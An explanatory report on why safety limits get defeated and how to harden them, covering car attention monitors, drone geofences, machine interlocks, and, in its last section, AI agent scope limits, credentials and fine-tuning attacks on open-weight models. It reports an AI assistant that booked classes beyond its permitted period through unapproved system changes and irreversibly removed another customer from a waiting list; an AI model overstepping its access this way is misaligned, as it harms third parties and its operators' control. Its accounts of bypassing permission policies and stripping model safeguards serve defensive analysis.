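Every area had at least one system that performed well, so it is hard to argue that the requirements are impractical. Two systems were available on the Lexus LS. Teammate began to slow the car after 16 seconds of inattention, but the other system took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings. Ford's two systems reacted immediately when the driver's face or the camera lens was covered, but did not detect that the driver's hands were full, a weakness that is also relevant to the Philadelphia crash.

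The tests include covering the camera, which some drivers do on purpose, but not using a wheel weight or an artificial face. A good rating would therefore show that a system responds properly to inattention and crude interference, but not that it can recognise a decoy. The results are also old. Tesla's two systems, for example, ran software from before the December 2023 recall.

In 2024, IIHS expected rapid improvement, but it appears to have published no further safeguard ratings. These ratings don't count towards its main safety awards, though IIHS (2026) toughened the criteria for those awards in other ways. The Ford Mustang Mach-E and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class both had poor safeguard ratings in 2024, but each earned a Top Safety Pick award in 2026. IIHS plans to add technology against risky driving to the criteria for its highest award, starting with speed assistance, with initial ratings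 due in 2027.

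## How can vehicles, drones and machines be made harder to tamper with?

An owner can work on a car or drone at home for as long as it takes, so makers should not expect any safeguard to hold against everyone. They can make tampering slower, more expensive and easier to detect, and reduce what users gain from it. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for companies that build industrial machines, recommends all four measures. It warns that people may defeat a safeguard even for little gain if doing so takes little time or material.

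### Signals that are harder to fake

A maker can start by choosing a proxy signal that more closely tracks what the limit is meant to ensure. Some cars, for example, have touch sensors in the steering wheel, which detect a hand even when it isn't turning the wheel. This should spare attentive drivers some needless prompts. But a driver can hold the wheel and still be distracted, as group B in the Volvo study was.

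Adding an independent sensor helps more. In 2020, IIHS recommended combining a driver-facing camera with measurements of how the driver steers and how quickly they respond to reminders. Its safeguard ratings also call for monitoring both gaze and hands. In 2024, BMW's system noticed when the driver's hands were off the wheel but did not react when IIHS testers covered the camera or the driver's face.

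If the software accepts either signal, a driver only has to fake the easier one. Requiring both makes cheating harder, but an honest driver then gets a warning whenever either sensor gives a wrong reading. Tesla's software is closer to accepting either, because it falls back on torque when the camera loses its view. The sensors should also have different weaknesses, since tracking the eyes and the head with the same camera adds little protection against someone who covers the lens.

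A liveness check tests whether the face in the camera's view belongs to a living person. The software can look for blinks, small movements and turns towards the mirrors, and an infrared or depth camera can pick up differences between skin and plastic. The software can also check whether the driver responds to its reminders. These checks would probably catch a motionless fake, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against the doll heads sold as decoys. They could also penalise drivers who sit very still or have a condition that affects their facial movements.

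Many guards on factory machines have an interlock, with a switch on the frame and a matching part, the actuator, on the door. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current standard on these interlocks, counts coins, tape, string and spare actuators among the foreseeable ways to defeat them. A coded actuator works only with a switch that recognises its code. The standard calls the coding low-level if there are at most nine variations and high-level if there are more than 1,000. With high-level coding, a spare from another machine is unlikely to work.

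DGUV also recommends checking whether the state of each switch fits what the machine is doing. If a worker has just changed a tool that can be reached only through the door, but the switch never registered the door opening, the switch may have been bypassed. A car could similarly flag a driver whose eyes have not moved for ten minutes. These checks need no new sensors, and a decoy has to behave plausibly over time to pass them.

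### Confirming a position

Geofences need a position that users cannot easily forge. Europe's Galileo satellites transmit a "digital signature" with their navigation data (European Commission, 2025). The service has been operational since July 2025 and is free, according to the EU space programme agency (EUSPA) page *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

The satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, which the operators have calculated from the data using a secret key. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key. The receiver checks that the key comes from the genuine series, then uses it to check the tag. Forgers cannot calculate a valid tag until the key is public, and by then the receiver no longer accepts new data tagged with it. To enforce this cutoff, the receiver needs the approximate time from another source.

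This proves that the data are genuine, but a receiver works out its position from how long the signals took to arrive, so someone who records real signals and rebroadcasts them late can change the apparent position without altering the data. Galileo's operators are developing a second service to protect the timing measurement. They began internal tests in December 2025 and aimed to encrypt the relevant signal on every satellite during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

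Receivers that rely on the American GPS satellites also have a gap in protection. Galileo's operators plan to broadcast information for authenticating GPS messages too, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* still described this as a future enhancement.

Signal authentication is better at stopping strangers from faking a drone's position than at stopping the drone's owner from evading a geofence. The owner has access to everything between the antenna and the flight controller and could alter the position after the receiver calculates it, so the drone also has to protect the position from that point on.

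Cross-checks with other sensors help against both. Accelerometers and gyroscopes show how a drone has moved since its last position, and a barometer shows changes in height. A car can compare its satellite position with its wheel speed, its map and the country of the mobile network it is using. These checks can expose a sudden jump or an impossible combination, such as the drone in Bochum whose pilot appeared to be on the French Riviera. They are not precise enough to replace satellite navigation for long, because small errors in motion sensors add up.

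The maker must decide what happens when sensor readings conflict. Refusing take-off is safe and only annoys an honest pilot. A drone already in the air needs a gentler response, such as a warning and a controlled landing.

### Protecting the software and the car's internal messages

Good sensors are of little use if the owner can change the software that interprets their readings. To prevent this, makers sign their firmware, the software built into a device. The maker creates a digital signature with a private key, and the device checks it with the matching public key before installing an update. Secure boot repeats the check each time the device starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the next program before running it, that program then checks the one after it, and so on. The device should also refuse old versions with known flaws, even though the maker once signed them.

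The CAN bus needs separate protection. A traditional CAN message carries a label for its contents but no proof of who sent it, so a control unit may accept a false message from an added module. The FSD unlocking devices exploited this weakness. The maker can fix it by giving the sending and receiving units a shared secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter prevents anyone from replaying a valid message they recorded earlier.

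Adding these codes to existing cars is difficult. A classic CAN message carries only eight bytes of data, so the code has to be short or take up additional messages. Each control unit also needs secure storage for its key and enough computing power to check messages without delay. Many older units have neither, and a software update cannot add the hardware.

Makers also need to remove their own shortcuts. DGUV tells machine builders never to deliver a machine with the spare parts or codes needed to defeat its guards, and to forbid their service staff from bypassing the guards. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the English edition of its 2020–2022 survey, 21.3% of respondents knew of cases in which a manufacturer's staff had defeated a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine. Tesla's hidden Autopilot setting raised the same problem in software. Engineers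 may need such a setting for testing, but signed firmware will not stop owners from using it if the maker leaves it in the cars it sells.

### Entitlements and remote attestation

If a car's own software determines whether a feature is allowed, an owner only has to feed the car false data to unlock it. With a server-held entitlement, the maker looks up the car in its own records and sends a signed permission that works only in that car and expires on a set date. A false message to the car about its country or place of manufacture does not change those records.

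A permission that expired after a few minutes would often stop working for honest owners, because cars lose their connection in tunnels, garages and remote areas. But one that lasted a month would let a car keep using the feature for weeks after the maker had withdrawn it.

An owner might still alter the software to ignore the permission. Remote attestation addresses this. The server sends the car a random number, and a protected chip signs that number together with a digital fingerprint of the software the car loaded at start-up. If the fingerprint matches an approved version, the server issues the permission. The random number shows that the car is not reusing an old answer.

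Remote attestation can confirm that a car is running approved software, but not that the software's inputs are genuine. A car with a doll's head in front of its driver-monitoring camera would pass, because its software is unaltered. It is therefore more useful for region locks and paid features than for attention monitors.

### Logs, penalties and safe shut-offs

Tamper evidence makes alteration detectable afterwards. A simple example is a seal that breaks when someone opens a control unit. In a log, each new entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. The device should also send copies of the log elsewhere, since an owner who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints that follow.

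Penalties should start mildly, because the first sign of trouble may be a mistake. For inattention, IIHS recommends this sequence:

1. The car shows a brief visual reminder.
2. It adds a sound or vibration and a more urgent visual message.
3. It uses visual, audible and physical alerts together.
4. It increases its distance from the vehicle ahead and pulses the brakes.
5. It turns on the hazard lights, slows gradually to a stop and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive.

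IIHS would also impose the lockout once a driver reached a maximum number of reminders. This would apply to drivers like the Autopilot volunteers, who rarely let a reminder escalate. The maximum would have to be set carefully, though, because systems that use torque sensors also send reminders to drivers whose hands are on the wheel.

Mueller and colleagues explain that the later steps use physical measures because alerts alone may not work on people who misuse the system deliberately. Drivers may also accept a lockout more readily if they know its purpose. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports that, after researchers explained why lockouts are used, most of the 604 owners surveyed agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

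Switching the system off abruptly can be more dangerous than the cheating. If a car detects a decoy at 70 mph, the driver may be asleep or looking at a phone, and cutting the steering assistance would leave nobody in control. Mueller and colleagues note that most systems that slow the car for an unresponsive driver keep it centred in its lane while slowing, and some also call for help. A car that detects a decoy should do the same unless the driver takes over.

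A driver using an unauthorised module may be fully attentive, so the car can usually warn them, hand over control in the normal way and refuse to start the feature again. A maker that withdraws features remotely, as Tesla did with unlocked FSD, should wait until the car is parked unless leaving them on is clearly more dangerous.

Even in a factory, where stopping the machine is usually safe, a poorly designed shut-off can encourage tampering. DGUV's checklist covers whether work can resume immediately after someone opens a guard and whether the half-finished workpiece is still usable. If each stop ruins a part, workers have another reason to bypass the guard.

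### The ISO 14119 procedure

ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, makes designers consider motive before they add stronger locks. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an explanation by a company that makes interlocks, sets out the procedure in the 2013 edition:

1. The designer applies the basic rules for choosing and installing an interlock. At this stage, an uncoded non-contact switch is acceptable only if the designer can reasonably expect that nobody will defeat it.
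2. The designer asks whether anyone is likely to have a motive to defeat the interlock. If not, the procedure ends.
3. If there is a motive, the designer tries to remove or reduce it, for example by adding special modes for setting up, changing tools, finding faults or watching the process. If this succeeds, no further measures are necessary.
4. If a motive remains, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat.

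The measures in the last step include mounting the switch out of reach, using a coded actuator, fixing parts permanently and having the control system check for signs of tampering.

Fortress Safety complained that the committee revising the standard was focusing on this last step instead of asking why an operator would want to defeat an interlock. If designers only make tampering harder, it argued, the problem "just moves elsewhere". The argument is fairly persuasive coming from a company that sells interlocks. DIN, the German standards body, lists a clause in the revised standard called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", so the committee did consider motive.

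To identify the motive, the standard uses a table developed by IFA, DGUV's research institute. Someone who knows the machine lists its operating modes, its guards and every task that workers carry out behind each guard. For each task, they record what a worker would gain by defeating the guard. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, lists 11 common gains:

- easier work
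- faster work
- greater machine capacity
- greater precision
- a better view
- better hearing of the process
- less physical effort
- less walking
- more freedom of movement
- smoother flow of material
- fewer interruptions

IFA's *A new app* (2018) explains that the assessor must also ask whether the chosen operating mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it with the guard in place. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, regardless of how the assessor has ranked the gains. The following entries, for an invented milling machine, show how this works.

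| Task | Does the mode permit it? | Can a worker do it with the guard in place? | Gain from defeating the guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cutting | Yes | Yes | None | No incentive |
| Watching the first cut of a new part | Yes | Yes | Better view | Incentive: enlarge the window |
| Aligning a tool while the machine moves | Yes | No | The job becomes possible | Unsafe: add a slow set-up mode |

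IFA counts any gain from tampering, however small, as an incentive to tamper. Tomei would instead score each gain and set an acceptable limit, and would also check the total because many small gains can add up to a strong motive. IFA's free web application, *MaSeM*, now carries out the assessment and produces a report.

The table cannot predict whether people will tamper. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah (2020), in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, point out that a designer doesn't know the stress or the safety culture in a customer's factory. They developed a longer list of 72 incentives for machines already in use, and five safety specialists tried it on 18 machines in four Quebec plants. The specialists found that workers had bypassed guards in 20 of the 37 activities they assessed. This doesn't show how common bypassing is, because the machines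 were chosen from those where it was known to happen.

The four companies answered yes to 82% of the questions about whether the tool was satisfactory. This suggests the tool is usable, but the study did not follow the plants to see whether tampering declined. Evidence that the ISO procedure reduces tampering is also lacking. DGUV's survey offers some indirect support. In it, 45.4% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as doors, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance.

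Car makers could use the same procedure for an attention monitor. If a driver wants to fool the monitor because it keeps prompting them while they are watching the road, the maker can remove that motive by using a better sensor. But no acceptable operating mode in a Level 2 car would let a driver sleep, so for a driver who wants to, the maker has to go on to the last step and make the monitor harder to fool.

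### Rewarding drivers who take part

A system can also discourage the behaviour its maker wants. In some Level 2 systems, a small steering correction switches off lane centring, and the driver has to reactivate it. Others allow what IIHS calls cooperative steering, in which the driver can adjust the car's position within the lane while the assistance stays on.

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these systems. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while the GM and Tesla ones were not. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint and said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

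When the video showed an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would drive hands-free. When it showed the car passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other group to say they would keep driving hands-free. They were 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving, IIHS reported. In these two situations, they were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side.

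The owners were responding to videos and may act differently in a moving car. The percentages compare the two groups and do not show how many owners in each would have kept their hands off the wheel. Owners of different brands may also have differed in other ways. However, each group included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain the result.

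Most owners thought their system was cooperative, whether or not it was. If the design influenced their answers, it probably did so through habit, since they did not understand how it worked. Alexandra Mueller suggested that drivers may become reluctant to steer because repeatedly reactivating the system is "a pain".

Cooperative steering might also have helped the Autopilot drivers who switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Tesla's recall included an optional setting that switches off the cruise control at the same time, which makes the change easier to notice but small steering corrections less convenient. IIHS (2024) warns in its rating protocol that systems that switch off in this way may discourage drivers from staying physically engaged.

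### Legitimate ways to unlock a limit

When people have a good reason to exceed a limit, giving them an official way to do so can make them less likely to tamper with it. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to an earlier edition of the interlock standard that alternative operating modes can remove the temptation to defeat a guard. For example, a machine might have a set-up mode in which a trained worker can open the guard, but the machine moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a control.

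Getting a restriction lifted officially has to be quicker and easier than tampering. DJI's drone unlock service could be too slow for emergencies. A better system could accept a signed approval from the aviation authority, automatically unlock the drone for the approved place, height and time, and lock it again when the approval expires.

A feature that lets users lift a restriction for legitimate reasons can also become a loophole. DGUV advises designers to make special modes difficult or impossible to misuse in normal operation. Limiting the machine to low speed in these modes works well, because few workers would choose to run production in a slow set-up mode. DJI's self-authorisation was a weaker safeguard, because the unlocked drone could fly as usual.

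Manufacturers cannot offer a legal way around every limit. For example, a car maker cannot let customers use Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a country that has not approved it. But it can refund those who paid for it and stop promising dates it may not meet, which would reduce the resentment that leads some owners to use unlocking devices.

### How many innocent owners would a detector accuse?

When few users cheat, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of those it flags. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000,000 cars, owners have modified 20,000 (2%). A detector that catches 95% of the modified cars and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 19,000 modified cars and 4,900 unmodified ones. About one flag in five would be wrong.

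The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common cheating is, as the second row of this table shows. The third row shows the result if every flagged car gets a second, equally accurate check whose errors are independent of the first check's.

| Invented fleet of 1,000,000 cars | Modified cars flagged | Innocent cars flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% modified, one check | 19,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
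| 0.2% modified, one check | 1,900 | 4,990 | 72% |
| 2% modified, two checks | 18,050 | about 25 | 0.1% |

A second check removes nearly all the false accusations, but it raises the number of modified cars missed from 1,000 to 1,950. In practice it would remove fewer false accusations, because the same unusual feature can mislead both checks. For example, an owner with a rare eye condition might fail two different tests of the face. A mechanic's inspection would be more independent than a second look at the same camera images.

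Repeated checks flag more innocent cars. If the maker ran the single check every month, and each month's mistakes were independent, it would flag about 57,000 innocent cars at least once in a year. A single flag should therefore lead to a warning or a further check, while permanent bans require much stronger evidence.

### Appeals, privacy and repair

An owner who gets a penalty needs to know what the car detected and how to dispute it. Makers have some reason to keep the details secret, because a full explanation would help people avoid detection next time, but they can still tell the owner which component or behaviour caused the flag, show any relevant images and offer an inspection. Someone outside the team that imposed the penalty should decide the appeal. If the penalty was wrong, the maker should restore the feature and refund lost subscription time.

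Keeping evidence for appeals can conflict with privacy. A liveness check needs detailed images of the driver's face, and a geofence log may reveal where someone lives and works. Processing the images inside the car and sending out only the result protects the driver better, but leaves no images to review if the result was wrong. One compromise would be to store a short encrypted clip in the car, which the owner could choose to release for an appeal. The maker should delete the clip after a fixed period and not use it for other purposes such as advertising.

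Tamper resistance can also make repairs harder. If control units accept messages only from parts with the right key, an independent garage may be unable to replace a broken unit without the maker's help. The owner then has to pay what the maker charges, and may be unable to get the repair at all if the maker goes out of business. Permanently fixed machine parts are also hard to replace. DGUV recommends welding, gluing or riveting an interlock's actuator in place, unless the interlock is likely to fail and need quick replacement.

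A maker can reduce the conflict between preventing tampering and allowing repairs by giving qualified garages a way to register replacement parts, using a permission that covers one vehicle and expires after the job. The car should record the change so that investigators can later tell a repair from tampering. Companies that adapt cars for disabled drivers need similar access because their work may involve the same steering and control systems.

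A lock that stops an owner from disabling an attention monitor can also stop them from fitting a cheaper part or using a feature the maker wants to sell separately. Owners would have more reason to accept locks if makers kept the strictest protection for functions that could injure someone and left the rest of the car open to modification.

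## How far can scope limits serve as a safety layer for AI agents?

Nobody can test a general-purpose AI agent on everything its users might ask it to do, but a company can test it on a list of tasks and then try to restrict it to those. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving, and criticises most audits of AI systems for ignoring the conditions in which people will use them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to one industry and lists 52 candidate uses in nine lines of business. Each operational design domain covers the task, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure.

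Relying on scope limits for safety assumes that tests show the agent is safe enough at certain tasks and that the limit keeps it to those tasks. The company controls the tests, but whether the limit holds depends partly on the users. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) holds that operating a system outside its domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain. An agent used outside its domain may still do no harm, but the test results are no longer a good reason to expect that.

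### The user who wants more

A narrow scope makes an agent easier to control but less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples where the added control is worth the lost usefulness, such as a customer service agent with standardised answers or an agent that processes claims. But people want agents largely because they are flexible, so a tight limit gives some users a motive to get round it.

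Suppose a company gives its support staff an agent that may answer customers and issue refunds of up to $100. One employee wants to settle a $300 complaint without asking a manager, and another wants help with a private project. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* expects an agent to recognise a request outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. This check should catch an employee who has misunderstood the rules, but it is weaker against one who disguises the request, because most of the agent's information about the purpose comes from the person instructing it.

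*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company has given an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

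A small share of users who can defeat a limit may account for most of the out-of-scope use it is meant to prevent. In the hypothetical service below, 5% of users can defeat the limit, and they would account for 60% of out-of-scope use if there were no limit.

| Invented service | Users | Out-of-scope tasks a month, no limit | Out-of-scope tasks a month, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who can defeat the limit | 50 | 60 | 60 |
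| Everyone else | 950 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

In this example, the limit holds for 95% of users but removes only 40% of out-of-scope use, because the other 5% account for the remaining 60%. Nobody has measured these shares for a real agent, but some concentration is likely, since the people who most want to exceed a limit have the most reason to learn how. If the 5%'s tasks were also twice as harmful as other people's, the limit would remove only 25% of the harm. If getting round the limit were so tedious that the 5% did half as much, it would remove 70% of out-of-scope use.

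### What carries over from cars and drones

Limits on agents share some weaknesses with those on cars. A keypress at a permission prompt, like torque on a steering wheel, is only a proxy for attention, and people come to provide it out of habit. People who get round limits at work will probably do so for much the same reason as the German factory workers, who mostly wanted to save time.

Scope is harder to measure for an agent than for a drone because deleting a file may be routine in one task and sabotage in another.

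Unlike a geofenced drone, which does not look for gaps in its own geofence, an AI agent can also find a way round a limit that its user never asked it to break. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe by making unapproved changes in the booking system. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

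The biggest difference is how much control the maker keeps. A company that hosts a model can change it for all users at once, whereas DJI had to wait for pilots to accept an update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that many safety procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use and withdraw a release. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all three, and it can't reverse the decision because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

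Even a hosted agent is only partly under central control, because users may be able to replace the program that carries out its commands, as subscribers did when they connected Claude to OpenClaw.

### Putting the check out of the user's reach

An agent needs a credential, such as a digital token, to act on an outside service like a bank or an email system. The credential can limit which operations the agent may perform, on which records, up to what amount and until when. The service checks each request against those limits and refuses anything outside them. In the refund example, the payment system would reject a $300 refund even if the employee had persuaded the agent and switched off every prompt.

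*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which a company should grant only the privileges a task needs:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step requires the chosen tool
- the details of the action, such as the recipient or the amount
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent

Companies often grant agents more access than their tasks require because it is easier. The extra access matters even when users behave well, since agents tend to use whatever access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

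The service should also check the credential at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if a system checks only at start-up. Keeping the credential away from the agent altogether also helps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credential, confirms that the agent has permission, and carries out the matching operation itself. A user who controls the agent then has no reusable credential to copy.

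*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes. This is the best argument for scoped credentials, but two things weaken it in practice. The study's system sets permissions partly from a written task description, so a user may be able to get more access by describing a bigger task. A user may also give the agent their own broader access. Scoped credentials therefore work best when someone other than the user issues them and the user could not take the forbidden action themselves.

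Permissions that each look harmless can also create a risk when chained together, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send email can leak the files. In the refund example, three refunds of $100 would settle the $300 complaint unless the payment system also capped the total per customer.

Employers can also set policies for the program on the employee's computer. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators stop its coding agent from skipping permission prompts. Anthropic offers a similar control for Claude Code, which downloads the employer's policy at start-up and checks for changes every hour. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes this control as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Users can bypass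 the policy without administrator rights on a computer the employer does not manage, though on a managed computer the operating system can protect the settings file from them.

Users can likewise remove the restrictions on a sandbox that runs on their own laptop, but not on one that runs on a server they have no rights to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes cloud platforms responsible for providing isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Under its division of work, developers limit permissions to the current task, and the organisations that deploy agents decide which actions need fresh authorisation.

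Logs should also be stored where neither the user nor the agent can edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in their example. A log on the service's own server can reveal patterns that a single request does not, such as repeated refunds to one customer. But it records which credential someone used, not why they used it. The agencies caution that when someone exploits a trusted agent, its actions can look legitimate in the records.

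All these defences can block legitimate work, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Wrongful refusals can also encourage circumvention, because an employee whose agent keeps failing at permitted tasks has a good reason to look for another agent.

### When the same people defeat both layers

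The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using overlapping layers of security. How much a second layer adds depends on who gets past it. Suppose 500 of a service's 10,000 users (5%) can defeat each of two layers.

| Share of those who beat the first layer who also beat the second | Users who pass both | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the layers are independent) | 25 | 0.25% |
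| 50% | 250 | 2.5% |
| 100% (the same people beat both) | 500 | 5% |

The first row comes from multiplying 5% by 5%, which is valid only if beating one layer makes a user no more likely to beat the other. That is doubtful for most pairs of limits, because skill and motive help with both, and a single change may defeat both at once. For example, a permission prompt and a sandbox on the same laptop may both depend on settings that the laptop's owner controls.

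A prompt on the laptop and a credential check at the bank are more independent, because someone who controls the laptop doesn't thereby control the bank's check. To measure how independent two layers are, a company should test the second on people who have already beaten the first. Testing each layer on a fresh group would show that 5% of people beat each one, but not how many could beat both.

### Models that anyone can download

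A service such as a bank can still check credentials and refuse an unauthorised payment when the agent runs on an open-weight model, because the check does not depend on which model sends the request. The developer, however, loses control over the model itself. To keep some of that control, developers have tried to build limits into the weights that are hard to remove by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data).

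Some methods train a finished model to resist later changes, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. On a 0-to-1 scale of compliance with harmful requests, each model's worst result was above 0.74.

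Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found defences performed much worse in independent tests than their developers claimed. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

Filtering the training data works differently, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist. In one version of the filter, a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents to keep harmless biology in the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers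 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid an alternative method that the team had applied after training.

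O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by an agent with a search tool. They also call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run a hundred could easily run more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The biology, chemistry and cyber security datasets they drew on, together with the accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to create.

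Later studies estimated the computing cost and looked for stronger methods. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. They price one of the original fine-tuning runs at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present those runs as attacks that the models resisted, so a full reversal might cost somewhat more. Even several times that price would deter few serious attackers.

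Maiwald and colleagues then ran their own test on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and later fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

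| Safeguard | Model size | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier defences, in independent tests | Various | Gave way within several hundred steps |
| Filter in *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| Filter for viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | Reversed for $47 to $79 of computing |
| Filter for medical text (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Reversed with 0.10 million tokens |
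| The same filter with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Reversed with 2.09 million tokens |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different subjects and tests of recovery. But within Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by about 20. The multiple was only three for their smallest model, so the method may work even better on larger models. However, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text on which the model had trained.

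Model size seems to help filtering too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring the removed capabilities took more resources in larger models. None of these experiments used models close to the size of today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether the trend continues. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, and that filtering should not be the only safeguard.

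Developers also cannot infer safety from the filter alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that two models can reveal equally little about the excluded data and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Leaving the data out therefore does not guarantee a minimum recovery time, and measuring that time requires attacking the model.

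Even a perfect filter would replace only a few scope limits, because filtering suits a narrow body of dangerous knowledge, such as how to alter a virus. Most limits on agents apply to ordinary abilities used in the wrong place or for the wrong purpose. A developer cannot remove an agent's ability to delete other people's files, for example, without also removing its ability to delete the user's own.

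### What imperfect limits still achieve

Scope limits, like alcohol interlocks, can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people who try to use an agent outside its scope are probably careless or curious, and many will stop at the first refusal.

Scope limits work best against accidents, because nobody is trying to get around them. The gym's booking system could have refused reservations outside the permitted period and any change to another customer's place, which would have stopped the assistant regardless of what its user wanted. Likewise, filtered models resist ordinary fine-tuning, which protects developers who might otherwise accidentally remove a safeguard without noticing.

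Limits also make misuse take more effort and make it easier to punish. An employee who has disguised a request or switched accounts can hardly claim it was a mistake, and the employer may be able to prove what happened from the logs. South Korean police could pursue the owners who unlocked FSD partly because unlocking it took a deliberate act. Enforcement is much harder with a downloaded model, since the developer may never learn that anyone broke the licence.

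Whether a partial reduction in misuse is good enough depends on the harm. Preventing 40% of improper refunds would be well worth the effort. But if a single out-of-scope use could kill many people, safety depends almost entirely on whether the limits stop the most determined user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and widening their access and autonomy in phases. Companies already use agents much more boldly, but this cautious advice fits what is known about how limits fail.

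### What a safety case should show

A safety case is a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on what a model cannot do from cases based on measures to control it. A scope limit normally belongs in a case based on control measures, because the agent could do the forbidden task if the limit failed.

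*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer pays a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and records how long the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It adds time for the accounts the team would have lost to bans. The developer then uses a model to compare this effort with the time real offenders would be willing to spend, and to estimate how much the assistant adds to the existing risk.

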